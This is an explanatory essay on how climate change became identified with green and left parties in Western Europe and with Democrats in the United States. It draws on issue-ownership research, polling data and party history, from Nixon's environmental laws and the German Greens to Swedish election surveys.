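# How climate change came to be seen as an issue of the left, and whether that turned conservatives against it

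## What does it mean for a party to own an issue?

Climate change is the warming of the Earth that comes mostly from burning coal, oil and gas. Voters in many democracies connect it with green parties and parties of the left, and Americans connect it with the Democratic Party and with Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president who presented a well-known film about it. American conservatives are much more likely than other Americans to doubt that people are causing the warming and to oppose government action against it. A popular explanation is that the left made climate its own cause and conservatives turned against it for that reason. If that is right, the same could happen with other issues, such as AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence.

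The explanation is tempting because Americans were not divided at first. In 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told the polling firm Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, according to the sociologist Riley Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* (2008). In March 2026 the figures were 28% and 82%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). The partisan gap, meaning the difference between the two parties' percentages, grew from 1 point to 54.

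The share rose by 36 points among Democrats over that period and fell by 19 among Republicans. So roughly two-thirds of the widening on this question came from Democrats becoming more convinced, and a theory about why conservatives turned away needs to account for only the other third. Some of the change may have happened without anyone changing their mind, since the people who call themselves Republicans in 2026 are not all the same people who did in 1997.

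The gap is about as wide on the cause of the warming. Three-quarters of Democrats and 21% of Republicans say it comes mostly from human activity, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). That gap has been at least 46 points since Pew began this series in 2016. Gallup's figures on cause are 90% and 28%, a gap of 62 points. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two polls. Nearly everyone in Gallup's poll chose either human pollution or natural change, while 29% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure or saw no solid evidence of warming.

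Republicans' views vary with ideology and age. In Pew's survey, 31% of moderate and liberal Republicans accept the human cause of climate change, compared with 14% of conservative ones. Acceptance falls from about four in ten among Republicans under 30 to 8% among those aged 65 and over. It rises with education only among Democrats, a pattern that a simple lack of information would not produce. Among Democrats, acceptance climbs from 63% of those with a high school diploma or less to 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, it stays at around one in five at every level of education, and postgraduates are more likely to blame natural patterns (48% against 29%).

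Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans in the same Pew survey wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, and that this gap has not dropped below 51 points in a decade.

### Competence and association

Issue ownership is a lasting link in voters' minds between a party and an issue, which gives that party an advantage when the issue matters. Political scientists usually trace the idea to two works. Ian Budge and David Farlie, in *Explaining and Predicting Elections* (1983), held that voters come to identify a party with an issue because the party has governed well on it. John Petrocik, writing about American presidential elections in 1996, described a reputation that a party earns through a long record of attending to certain problems and proposing new ways to deal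 with them, which convinces voters that it is more sincere than its rival about solving them. He thought that most voters want a problem fixed but have no strong view on how government should fix it, and that they trust the party with the reputation to do so.

These definitions conflate two ideas, competence ownership and associative ownership. Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere (2015) reviewed 35 studies in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership* and found that most of them also conflated the two. Competence ownership is the belief that a party would handle an issue better than its rivals. Associative ownership belongs to the party that first comes to mind when a voter thinks of the issue, whether or not the voter trusts that party.

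Most of the surveys measured only competence. The standard American question, from the American National Election Study, is which of the two parties the respondent trusts to do a better job on each issue. Loyal supporters name their own party for almost everything. Therriault tested alternative wordings in 2009 and found the standard one the most open to partisan bias. Wagner and Zeglovits interviewed 20 people in depth about how they reached their answers and found that many considered how much the party cared about the issue, or what position it took. This is a serious defect for the present question, because a conservative who says that Democrats would handle climate badly may be revealing little more than which party he or she votes for.

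In *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) tried to avoid the problem in a study of Belgium. Belgium has separate party systems in Dutch-speaking Flanders and French-speaking Wallonia, so it serves as two cases. After the 2009 elections, they asked representative samples of 908 Flemish and 787 Walloon voters "which party you spontaneously think about when you think about the issue". They added that this need not be the party whose position the voter found most compelling.

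On the environment, 87% of the Flemish voters and 85% of the Walloons named the Greens. The next strongest link among the ten issues was between the Walloon Socialists and social security, at 63%. Even the link between immigration and the Flemish extreme right reached only 50%.

The researchers then compared association with competence in a second survey, a web panel of 6,624 Flemish voters. The panel was not representative, so its percentages describe only its members. These voters also scored each party from 0 to 10 on its suitability to deal with the issue. The researchers counted a party as a voter's competence owner if it got that voter's top score and the score was at least 5, so ties could give one voter several owners. On the environment, 95% of the panel thought of the Greens first, but the Greens were a competence owner for 59%, compared with 35% for the Liberals and 28% for the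 Christian Democrats. More than a third of the panel therefore thought of the Greens first but either rated another party higher or gave no party at least 5.

Across all the issues in the panel, voters' ratings of a party's competence had a correlation of 0.68 with how much they liked its ideas (1 would be a perfect match), while associating a party with an issue had a correlation of only 0.05 with liking its ideas. A Flemish voter who cannot stand the Greens still thinks of them when the environment comes up. Association is therefore the better measure for a theory about conservatives, because the theory requires them to associate the issue with a party they don't trust to handle it.

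Walgrave and colleagues found that being associated with an issue helped a party win votes only among people who considered the issue important, and then by no more than a few percentage points on average. The distinction between the two kinds of ownership is also harder to apply in the United States. With only two parties, the one that talks about an issue most is usually also the one that more voters trust on it, so Walgrave and colleagues expect the two kinds to overlap strongly there.

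### How parties win an issue and keep it

Parties seem to come to own an issue mainly by giving it attention. Stiers and Dassonneville (2024), in *How parties can shape their competence reputations*, assembled data on 130 parties in 108 elections across 18 countries, from 1969 to 2019, and compared each party's reputation on an issue with its own reputation at other times. When a party gave one more percentage point of its manifesto to an issue, the share of voters who thought it the most competent on that issue rose by about 0.10 points. The increase was 0.18 points for opposition parties, and they found no reliable effect for parties in government. If the relation is linear, an opposition party that went from 10% to 30% of its manifesto on the environment would gain only about 3.6 points. Green parties do give the environment that much space, though. The Swiss Greens gave it 47% of their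 2011 manifesto, while the average issue gets about 6% of a manifesto.

A party may also talk about an issue because it already has the reputation, so Stiers and Dassonneville also ran an experiment. They showed 1,600 Dutch respondents pairs of invented parties and asked which would better handle the issue the respondent cared about most. The attention a party gave the issue again strongly influenced their choices. Extreme parties did worse, which the researchers had not expected.

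For parties in power, results also matter. In the same data, governing parties gained about 1.9 points of perceived competence on unemployment for each point that unemployment fell. Voters' perceptions of a party's position matter too. In *Why parties gain votes when the public perceives them shifting to the right*, Adams and colleagues (2023) found across 15 democracies that a party gains ownership of the economy as an issue when voters see it moving right.

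Researchers have disagreed about how long ownership lasts, partly because they were looking at different things. Seeberg's *How Stable Is Political Parties' Issue Ownership?* (2016) found more stability than change over time, and more similarity than difference between countries. Individual voters are far less steady. *The (in)stability of voters' perceptions of competence and associative issue ownership* (Tresch and Feddersen, 2018) followed a panel of Swiss voters before the 2015 election and found that 49.2% of answers about the most competent party changed between early summer and the campaign, compared with 37.5% of answers about which party cared most. A party's reputation can stay stable despite these changes because people who drift away from it and people who drift towards it largely cancel out. The Swiss Greens remained the public's owner of the environment throughout.

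Rivals can somewhat weaken a party's reputation for competence on an issue. For *Issue Ownership Stability and Change*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Nuytemans (2009) inserted a fake item into a real Belgian television news broadcast and showed it to 4,920 members of a Flemish web panel. In each version, one or two party leaders set out their party's view on an issue for about 30 seconds, and viewers rated the parties' competence from 0 to 10 before and after watching.

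- A leader who talked about defence, which no party owned, gained about 0.3 points.
- A leader who talked alone about another party's issue gained almost as much, 0.27.
- When the owner of the issue appeared in the same item, the challenger gained nothing. One of the two pairings behind this result was the Green leader against the Socialist leader on climate.

The effects are small, but they came from limited exposure. A governing party with constant access to the news could presumably have a larger effect, at least until the party that owns the issue responds.

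Association is harder for a rival to take over. In later experiments that Walgrave and colleagues describe in their review, parties that campaigned on an issue voters associated with a rival did not gain that association, and could even strengthen the rival's by reminding voters of the link. This is a problem for a conservative party that wants to talk about climate. Associations can still change over decades. The Swiss People's Party began as a small agrarian party, but it claimed immigration, which had not been part of its traditional programme, and became the party that Swiss voters associate with the issue.

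That fits a wider view in this literature that parties can claim new issues much more easily than they can take over old ones. Walgrave and De Swert (2007), in *Where does issue ownership come from*, trace the argument to earlier work on party manifestos. De Bruycker and Walgrave (2013) add that journalists help link a party to an issue when they cover the issue by quoting that party. When climate was a new issue, a party that adopted it early and kept talking about it could expect to be associated with it for a long time, even among voters who never came to trust the party.

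### Ownership without rejection

None of this establishes how the other side's voters will feel about the problem itself. The most useful work on that question is *Partisan Priorities* (2013), by the American political scientist Patrick Egan. Americans consistently trust Republicans more on crime and national security, and Democrats more on education and the environment. Egan attributes this trust to the priority each party gives its own issues in lawmaking and spending when it holds power. He found that the party that owns an issue neither performs better on it nor offers more popular policies. That party also tends to be ideologically rigid on the issue, and so pays less attention to what citizens want from the policy.

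Egan calls most such issues "consensus issues", which the chapter *Consensus Issues* defines as those where liberals and conservatives alike would support government action and spending on a goal, such as less crime or better schools, all else being equal. Because these goals are so popular, neither party can risk opposing them, and the parties compete over how urgent the goal is, how well the government has done and which policy would work. On abortion, gay rights and gun rights, the parties disagree about the goal itself, and Egan thinks the concept of ownership has little use for them.

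One party's ownership of an issue is not enough by itself to make the other party deny that the problem exists. Democrats accept that burglaries happen even though Republicans own the issue of crime, and Republicans accept that illiteracy exists even though Democrats own education.

Gallup's 2026 poll allows a rough test of whether issue ownership explains Republicans' low concern about climate change. Only 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about climate change, but 38% worry that much about pollution of drinking water, according to the news agency UPI (2026). Democrats own the environment in general, so their ownership cannot by itself explain a sixfold difference between two environmental problems. The whole difference may be due to dirty water affecting people more directly and being cheaper to fix. Climate change may also have a political meaning that drinking water lacks.

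"Left-coding" refers to that further meaning, the perception that caring about a problem marks a person as belonging to the left. A voter can know that the Greens talk about climate most (association) without thinking that a neighbour who worries about it must be a leftist (left-coding). Pollsters seldom measure left-coding directly. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by the climate communication centres at Yale and George Mason universities, found that 57% of Americans in April 2026 called global warming a political issue and 69% called it a scientific one, but a person can call an issue political without assigning it to a side.

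Conservatives can doubt climate science without opposing climate policy, and the reverse. Giving the issue low priority is different from both. In an earlier survey by the same two centres, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), only 8% of Republican voters said that global warming would be very important to their vote in the 2026 congressional elections, against 61% of Democrats. Yet 76% of liberal and moderate Republicans and 45% of conservative Republicans supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Only 14% of conservative Republicans told Pew that humans are the main cause of the warming. The samples and wordings differ, but many conservatives who doubt the science seem willing to accept a rule based on it. Their support depends heavily on the kind of policy, however, and only 26% of conservative Republicans supported moving the whole economy to clean energy by 2050.

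Much apparent rejection may therefore be indifference, or dislike of particular measures. Egan's framework explains both easily, because they are ordinary disagreements about priorities and policies. It does not explain why people would come to doubt the facts, which is the part of the American case that most needs explaining.

### The causal claim, step by step

The claim that left-wing ownership turned conservatives against climate science is really a chain of four claims. Each could fail separately.

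1. **One side takes up the issue early.** Manifestos, speeches, bills and votes can settle this, provided that they carry dates. They have to show green or left parties giving climate more attention than their rivals did, at a time when conservative parties had not yet settled into opposition. If conservative leaders were pressing for action in the same years, the head start was smaller than people remember.

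2. **Voters link the issue to that side.** The best evidence is a question like the Belgian one, repeated over the years, with the answers of conservative voters reported separately. Such series are rare. Where they do not exist, researchers can count which politicians appeared in climate news, though coverage is only a likely cause of the link and not the link itself. The claim also needs some sign of left-coding, since voters can associate a party with an issue and think nothing more of it.

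3. **The other side reacts against the link.** This can happen in two ways. In the first, ordinary conservatives hear a Democrat call for action and move away from the position because of who endorsed it. Political scientists call the Democrat's stance an out-group cue and the movement a backlash. In the second, conservative politicians do the reacting, perhaps because they see no gain in helping a rival's cause, and their voters then follow an in-group cue, meaning the stance of their own party. Experiments can test the first by giving people the same message from different messengers. The second is harder, because it depends on politicians' motives, and a politician who dislikes regulation or represents a coal district would have opposed climate policy whoever owned it. Dunlap leaned towards the second account in 2008, suggesting that sceptical Republican and conservative leaders had led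 their voters to follow suit.

4. **Doubt about the facts follows.** Opposition to a carbon tax is not enough here. Researchers need to see belief in the science fall among conservatives after the reaction began, ideally by interviewing the same people more than once, so that they can tell changed minds from changed party membership. They also need to rule out a shorter route, in which people dislike the cost of the remedy and talk themselves out of the problem with no help from the left's reputation.

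Comparisons between countries test the whole chain. If conservatives in a place like Flanders mostly accept the science even though nearly nine in ten voters associate the issue with the Greens, then the first two steps are not enough to produce the fourth.

Timing is the hardest thing to get right, because cause and effect can also run the other way. Republican politicians may have turned against climate policy first, because of its cost or because of who funded their campaigns. That would have left Democrats as the only large party promising to act, and voters would have come to link climate with them by default. In either case, a later poll would show a strong link to the Democrats and a great deal of Republican doubt, so only evidence about which came first can tell the two histories apart.

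## How did green and left parties come to own climate in Western Europe?

The first green parties grew out of the protest movements of the 1970s, above all the campaigns against nuclear power. They were not founded to stop global warming, which only a few atmospheric scientists studied at the time. Britain had a small ecological party from 1973. A Swiss green won the movement's first seat in a national parliament in 1979, and Belgian greens entered their national parliament in 1981.

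The German party became the best known. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the project eventually collapsed. Similar protests elsewhere led to green lists in local and state elections, and in January 1980 delegates met in Karlsruhe to found a national party, now called Bündnis 90/Die Grünen. According to the party's own chronicle, the delegates came from citizens' initiatives and from the women's, peace and environmental movements. DW's *Germany's Green party* adds that the new party's informal style attracted veterans of the 1968 student protests. Protest against new NATO missiles then helped the Greens win seats in the federal parliament, the Bundestag, in 1983.

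Sweden's Greens also came out of the dispute over nuclear power, but the main anti-nuclear party of the 1970s was the Centre Party, a former farmers' party that governed with liberals and conservatives. In 1979, 51% of Centre voters named energy as an important reason for their vote, against 16% of Social Democratic voters, according to the Swedish election surveys compiled in Stenman (2026), *Miljö-, klimat- och energiopinionen i Valundersökningarna 1979–2024*. Opponents of nuclear power founded a separate green party in 1981, after a referendum left the reactors running.

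Much of the older left thought the environment trivial. *Everybody Talks About the Weather* (Milder 2024) describes a poster that West German student socialists made famous in 1968. It showed Marx, Engels and Lenin under a slogan borrowed from a railway advertisement, "Everybody talks about the weather. Not us." Weather stood for small talk, and the poster implied that serious people dealt with capitalism instead.

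The Social Democrat Willy Brandt was an early exception. In 1961 he promised that the sky over the Ruhr, West Germany's most polluted industrial region, would be blue again. The economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, compared the pledge to a throat lozenge. A spokesman for Erhard's party, the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU), called it "a sure recipe for state bankruptcy".

### Post-materialism and its critics

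The best-known explanation of why green parties appeared when they did comes from the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people value most, throughout their lives, what was scarce when they were young. Europeans who grew up with war and depression wanted order and stable prices. Their children grew up with peace and prosperity, took both for granted, and cared more about self-expression, having a say and the quality of life. A society's values therefore change slowly, as one generation replaces another.

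Inglehart measured this by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting free speech. He classed people who chose the first two as materialists, those who chose the last two as post-materialists, and everyone else as mixed. On this account, young and educated post-materialists formed their own parties because those built around wages and taxes held little interest for them.

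The thesis describes the early Greens well. In their election platform, Die Grünen (1990) called for a new idea of the quality of life that put human values before material ones, and for a society that was ecological, feminist, non-violent and multicultural. People drawn to the party by the environment therefore encountered the rest of its programme too, and this probably did as much as any single policy to place the environment on the left.

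Critics have attacked both Inglehart's index of post-materialism and its link to environmental concern. Scott Flanagan argued in the 1980s that Inglehart had conflated how much people care about money with how much they respect authority. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt showed in 1991 that the index moved with the economy. It offered inflation as a worry but not unemployment, so when prices steadied and jobs disappeared, some worried people were counted as post-materialists because no other option fit them better. Steven Brechin and Willett Kempton pointed out in 1994 that people in poor countries were as concerned about the environment as people in rich ones. Inglehart replied that people in poor countries were worried because their own air and water were filthy, whereas in rich countries concern depended more on people's values.

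Swedish data are further evidence against the thesis. Since 1982 the election surveys have asked voters to rate, from 0 to 10, a proposal to build an environmentally friendly society even if it means a lower material standard of living, which is close to a direct test of post-materialism. If the thesis were right, forty years of generational replacement should have raised the average rating. In Stenman's tables it was 5.6 in 1982 and 5.8 in 2022, with a peak of 6.4 in the 1980s and a low of 5.0 in 2006. In 1982 voters under 30 were also slightly less willing to make the trade than voters over 65 (5.4 against 5.9). The wording has varied a little, but hardly enough to hide a large rise in support.

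Inglehart's account therefore seems to explain who founded and joined green parties better than it explains who cares about the environment. In 1988, Centre voters rated the same proposal 7.0 and Social Democrats rated it 6.3. There was a good deal of environmental concern outside the left, and other parties could have organised it.

### Climate goes to the party that already had the environment

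Climate reached European politics in the second half of the 1980s, after acid rain, dying forests and the Chernobyl accident of 1986. By then the German Greens had spent several years in parliament as the party of the environment. Climate was a slightly awkward issue for them because they opposed nuclear power, and its supporters were quick to point out that nuclear power stations emit almost no carbon dioxide.

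Voters still seem to treat climate as part of the environment. The Swedish polling firm Novus asked about environment and climate as one issue until late 2022 and has asked about them separately since. In Novus' *Bästa parti i politiska sakfrågor* (2026), a survey of 1,029 people that August, 31% said the Greens had the best policy on climate, and 31% said so on the environment. No other party's figure differed by more than one point between the two. A party that wanted to own climate separately from the environment would have had to persuade voters to distinguish between them, which most voters do not do.

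### The conservatives who acted early

Herbert Gruhl came closest to making ecology a conservative cause. He sat with the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag from 1969 to 1978 and was their environment spokesman, according to the weekly Jungle World. In 1975 he published *Ein Planet wird geplündert* ("A Planet Is Being Plundered"), a bestseller that attacked economic growth and nuclear power. His reasons were conservative. In *Das Grüne Manifest*, he and Meves began from the duty to children, grandchildren and later generations, and wanted to bring the economy back into harmony with the laws of nature.

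Few in his party agreed, and in 1978 he left to found Green Action Future. *Conservative Ecologists in the German Green Party* (Nishida, 2022) stresses that the Greens began as an alliance of several groups, including Gruhl's, although many people now think of them as the party of the 1968 generation. Gruhl lost the election for party chairman, according to Wikipedia's *Ecological Democratic Party*. He and other conservatives soon left the Greens to form the party of that name, which has stayed tiny.

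The Ideas on Europe blog post *Forty years of green* takes Gruhl as proof that environmental concern was not intrinsically leftist. His ideas support that claim, but his career also shows that the party system left little room for them, since the CDU would not give up growth and the Greens would not give up the rest of their programme.

Conservatives in government did more about climate than Gruhl could. In 1987, when Helmut Kohl's CDU led the government, the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on protecting the atmosphere. It had a CDU chairman and included scientists and members of parliament from all parties. In 1990 the commission recommended cutting West Germany's carbon dioxide emissions by 30% by 2005, and the government adopted a target of about 25%, which was ambitious for the time.

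In September 1988 Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative British prime minister and a chemist by training, warned the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, that humanity might have begun "a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". She repeated the warning at the United Nations the next year and opened a government centre for climate research in 1990. In 1995 Angela Merkel, then environment minister under German chancellor Helmut Kohl, chaired the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, in Berlin. The conference agreed to negotiate binding emissions limits for rich countries, which led to the Kyoto Protocol two years later.

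German and British conservatives took up climate change, as distinct from other environmental issues, about as early as anyone who held power. This complicates any account in which the left got there first. Yet neither party came to own the issue, probably for several reasons.

One explanation is that conservatives acted from government. In Stiers and Dassonneville's data, governing parties that gave an issue more attention did not reliably improve their reputation on it. A commission that includes every party may be an excellent way to make policy, but it helps a party's reputation even less, because voters have no reason to connect the result with the chairman's party.

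Conservative attention was also brief. Thatcher complained in her memoirs that no television crew had come to film the Royal Society speech, and she left office in 1990. *Who Owns the Environment?* (Thompson 2019), a study for the polling firm Ipsos, reports that the share of Britons who named the environment as an important national issue peaked at 35% in July 1989 and had not returned to that level thirty years later. By 2002 Thatcher had written that plans to alter the climate offered an excuse for worldwide socialism.

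Mainstream conservative parties also had an incentive to avoid talking about climate, because talking about a rival's issue mostly reminds voters of the rival. *The politicisation of climate change attitudes in Europe* (Fisher, Kenny and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Tarik Abou-Chadi which found that these parties tend to play down green issues when green parties gain votes.

In Germany, the Greens' ten-year lead on the environment might be enough of an explanation on its own. It explains less in Britain, where the Greens were marginal at general elections and the Conservatives faced fairly little competition on the issue in 1988. The more likely reason there is that the Conservatives stopped talking about it.

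### The weather election of 1990

The German Greens first put climate at the centre of a national campaign in 1990, and it went badly. The election on 2 December was the first in the reunified country, and almost every other party was talking about unification. The West German Greens reversed an old railway slogan that student socialists had used to mock small talk: "Everybody talks about Germany. We're talking about the weather." According to Milder, their posters listed the ozone hole, smog, the greenhouse effect, storms and acid rain, and the candidates toured the country in a chartered train called the "Ultimate Climate Express".

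In the 1990 election, the West German Greens won 4.8% in the west, down from 8.3% in 1987, and lost all 44 of their seats. German parties normally need 5% to enter the Bundestag, and for this one election the rule applied separately in the east and the west. The Christian Science Monitor's *Greens Take Losses in Bundestag* (1990) said the result went against all predictions. An eastern alliance of Greens and former dissidents, which had not used the slogan, won 6.1% in the east and eight seats.

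The simplest reading is that owning an issue helps a party only when voters are giving that issue attention. Voters were deciding about something else, on which the Greens had little to offer and were openly lukewarm. Nothing suggests that the Greens had lost their reputation on the environment. The Belgian survey results also fit this reading.

The damage was smaller than the result suggests, though. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Wähleranteile der Parteien bei der Bundestagswahl 1990* puts the combined vote of the western and eastern Greens at 5.1% of the national total. If they had merged before the election, as they did soon after it, they would have kept a sizeable group in parliament. Years of fighting between radicals and pragmatists had also exhausted the western party. The merged party returned to parliament in 1994 with 7.3%.

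Sweden had a similar episode without a reunification to complicate it. In 1988, after a summer of dead seals and algal blooms, 46% of voters named the environment as a reason for their choice of party, and the Greens entered parliament. Three years later, during an economic downturn, the figure was 25%, and the Greens lost every seat.

Later elections seem to fit the rule less well. Stenman's figure fell to 7% in 2002, far below the level at which the Greens had lost their seats, yet they stayed in parliament with 4.6% of the vote. In Britain, Thompson found no statistically significant relationship between the importance people attached to the environment and the share who intended to vote Green. A party that owns an issue benefits when voters care about it, but an electoral system, a recession or a popular rival can easily outweigh that benefit.

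### How the rest of the left took it up

Larger parties of the left adopted climate as an issue too. If only green parties had done so, it might have stayed a speciality of small parties, and conservatives could have treated it that way. Fisher and colleagues describe two pressures on the larger parties. The first was that fewer workers voted by class, so some older left parties widened their appeal to include environmentalism and other new causes. This may have weakened class voting further by attracting environmentally minded voters from elsewhere. The second was competition from green parties. Fisher and colleagues cite work by Jae-Jae Spoon and colleagues, who found that traditional left parties emphasized the environment more when a green party threatened them, especially when the issue was salient.

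The German Social Democrats moved towards the Greens' positions as the two parties began to govern together. They had backed nuclear power in government in the 1970s, but they formed the first state coalition with the Greens in Hesse in 1985 and resolved after Chernobyl to abandon nuclear power within ten years. The two parties governed the whole country from 1998 to 2005, and in that time they taxed energy use, subsidised renewable power and legislated an end to nuclear energy. In Scandinavia, social democrats sometimes acted before green parties pressed them to. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Labour prime minister of Norway, chaired the UN commission that popularised the phrase "sustainable development" in 1987, and a Social Democratic government in Sweden introduced one of the world's first carbon taxes in 1991.

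Copying the greens can help a mainstream left party while the green party is new, but it tends to backfire once the green party is established, according to research by Zack Grant and James Tilley that Fisher and colleagues summarise. This fits the Belgian experiments, which suggested that once voters associate an issue with one party, it is hard for another to take it over. Social democrats also had coal miners and car workers among their voters, and some of these parties still struggle to reconcile those workers' interests with the demands of environmentally minded voters.

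Voters divided along party lines over the environment later than politicians did. In 2010, only 5% of Swedish Social Democratic voters named the environment as a reason for their vote, the same share as among voters of the Moderates, the main conservative party. By 2022, the share had risen to 28% among Social Democratic voters and 8% among Moderate voters.

Where green parties are weak, left parties have tended to own the climate issue themselves. Thompson reports that people in Spain most strongly associated climate policy with Unidos Podemos, an alliance of left parties. Greens linked climate to the left without needing a successful party in every country.

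### What the ownership polls show

Sweden has unusually good polling on which parties own the climate issue. All the figures in the table measure competence ownership, and they depend heavily on how pollsters word the question.

| Swedish series | What respondents were choosing | Share naming the Greens |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson (Ipsos data) | The party with the best policy on environment and climate | 58% in June 2013, 26% in June 2018 |
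| Stenman (election surveys) | Which parties have a good policy on the environment, and which a bad one | 56% in 2014, 19% in 2022 |
| Novus | The party with the best policy on climate, one party at most | 24% in November 2022, 31% in August 2026 |

The Greens joined a national government for the first time in 2014, and their reputation on their main issue then fell by more than half. Governing required them to compromise, and the Centre Party gave voters an alternative. In the Ipsos series, the Greens' lead over the Centre Party on the issue shrank from 50 points to 9.

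The 19% in 2022 looks too low, however. That survey let respondents name several parties, which should produce higher figures than a question that allows only one, yet Novus found 24% in the month of the election. The Centre Party's rating also dropped from 26% to 9% in the election surveys between 2018 and 2022, so some of the fall may come from how the survey was done.

Since returning to opposition, the Greens have recovered somewhat. In August 2026, 31% of voters preferred their climate policy, three times the share for the next parties, the Moderates and the far-right Sweden Democrats, at 10% each. Another 27% chose no party or did not know. Novus comments that the Greens on climate, like the Sweden Democrats on immigration, own the description of the problem more than its solution. This is close to the definition of associative ownership, and may explain why the Greens lead by so much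 even though fewer than a third of voters prefer their policy.

The wider left owns the issue less securely. In *Partiernas sakfrågeägarskap*, Solevid (2026) used a 2025 survey that asked "which party or parties" have a good policy in each area, and classed the environment among the issues with a clear owner. But when she weighted the parties by size and compared the two blocs, the opposition (the left, green and Centre parties) led the governing right by only 7 points on the environment, compared with 15 on health care and 16 on gender equality.

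In Germany's 2025 election, the Greens' support rested heavily on climate. *Bundestag Election in Germany on 23 February 2025* (Neu and Pokorny, 2025) reports that environment and climate were the dominant issue for 62% of Green supporters. When another institute asked all voters what mattered most for their decision, 19% named climate protection. Germans had called the 2021 vote a "climate election", but by 2025 only one voter in four still put climate among their top three issues, according to the German Economic Institute, IW (2025). The Greens fell from 14.7% to 11.6%, which was still the second-best result in their history. These surveys asked about voters' motives, not which party they trusted on climate, so they are better evidence of who votes on climate than of which party owns the issue. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot topic, widespread support* (2026) found that majorities of every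 party's voters still call climate protection important.

None of these polls measures whether people saw climate as a left-wing issue, but Fisher and colleagues looked for something close to that in a survey of 15 Western European countries from 2016 and 2017. People who placed themselves on the left were more worried about climate and more likely to blame human activity. Their views on income equality, gender, gay rights and immigration did not fully explain the link, so climate had become a separate part of the left-right divide. The survey cannot show whether people took their climate views from their side or chose their side partly because of climate.

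Swedish election surveys suggest that green and left parties came to own the issue late. In 1988, 48% of voters clearly on the left named the environment as a reason for their vote, as did 47% of those somewhat to the right and 28% of those furthest right. In 2014, the figures were 15% for the clearly left and 12% for the somewhat right. By 2022, they were 44% and 9%. The Greens first entered parliament in 1988 by campaigning on the environment, so a green party campaigned on the issue for about 25 years without moderate right-wing voters becoming much less likely than the left to vote on it.

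## How did climate become a Democratic issue in the United States?

The US Green Party has never won a seat in Congress. Only the candidate with the most votes in a district wins, so a small party mostly hurts the large party closest to it. This gives environmentalists good reason to work inside one of the two large parties, as the political scientist David Karol argues in *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019). In 1970, it was not yet clear which party that would be.

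### Nixon's laws and the first scores

Richard Nixon, a Republican president, signed much of the legislation on which American environmental policy still rests, including the National Environmental Policy Act and the Endangered Species Act. He also set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, and the Senate passed that year's Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0. Nixon had little personal commitment to the issue, but he wanted to keep it from Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator who looked likely to run against him. In 1972 he vetoed a clean water bill, which Congress then passed over his veto with many Republican votes. Still, he would hardly have competed with Muskie for the issue if he thought voters already saw it as a Democratic one.

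The longest record of how the parties divided comes from the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that environmental leaders founded in 1970. It scores each member of Congress from 0 to 100, based mainly on how often they vote the way it wants. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) analysed these scores from 1969 to 2016. In the first Congress of that period, most members had mixed records. Democrats scored only modestly higher on average, because many southern and western Democrats voted against the League and a fair number of north-eastern Republicans voted with it. By 2015–16 most members scored close to 0 or 100, divided along party lines. The change was gradual and similar in both chambers. In 2025, 118 Democrats got a perfect score, according to *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* (Cama 2026).

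The scores probably overstate the division today. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *2025 Scorecard Report*, the experts who choose the votes look for ones that distinguish members from one another, and they leave out nearly everything on which the parties agree. The 2025 scores also cover voting rights and the confirmation of presidential nominees, so a Republican with green views could lose points for reasons largely unrelated to the environment.

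Geography seems to explain some of the change. Southerners fell from 35% of congressional Democrats in 1971–72 to 17% in 2015–16, and rose from 16% to 45% of congressional Republicans. At first, energy and mining employed slightly more people in Democratic constituencies than in Republican ones, but by the end of the period their share of jobs was three times as large in Republican constituencies.

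But something other than geography was dividing the parties. Two senators from the same state answer to the same voters and industries, so they should vote alike if geography were the main cause. Karol looked at states that had elected one senator from each party and found that the gap between those senators was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the whole Senate. In a few Congresses it was wider.

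### How environmental groups joined the Democrats

Karol thinks organised groups made climate a Democratic issue. He treats a party as a coalition of "intense policy demanders", groups that care a great deal about certain policies and work for the politicians who deliver them. Manufacturers had leaned Republican since the nineteenth century, when the party gave them protective tariffs. Unions later joined the Democrats, which made business more loyal to the Republicans. Environmentalists arrived later still, and most of what they wanted would cost some businesses money. Democrats could agree to it more easily than Republicans could, although some unions objected too.

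On this account, the Republicans mostly adjusted their positions to keep groups they already had, while the Democrats brought in a new one. Bringing in a new group is slow because incumbents with other loyalties resist, and the party changes fully only as they leave office. That would explain why the voting gap took decades to open.

The endorsements fit this fairly well. In 1976 the League called the Democratic candidate, Jimmy Carter, "outstanding" and President Gerald Ford "hopeless", but it endorsed neither. It endorsed Carter in 1980, when his opponent was Ronald Reagan, and has endorsed every Democratic nominee since. The Sierra Club, one of the oldest and largest environmental organisations, also endorsed the Democratic nominee in 1984. By the early 1990s environmental groups were giving their campaign money overwhelmingly to Democrats, according to Karol. The fossil fuel industries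 did not yet favour Republicans as heavily. In 1990 Republicans received 62% of the oil and gas industry's donations and 59% of the coal industry's.

Reagan gave environmentalists many reasons to side with the Democrats. During the 1980 campaign he backed the Sagebrush Rebellion, a movement of westerners who wanted more development of federal land, telling a crowd to "count me in as a rebel". As president he put James Watt in charge of the interior department and Anne Gorsuch in charge of the EPA. Both set out to loosen regulation and resigned in 1983 after long fights with Congress.

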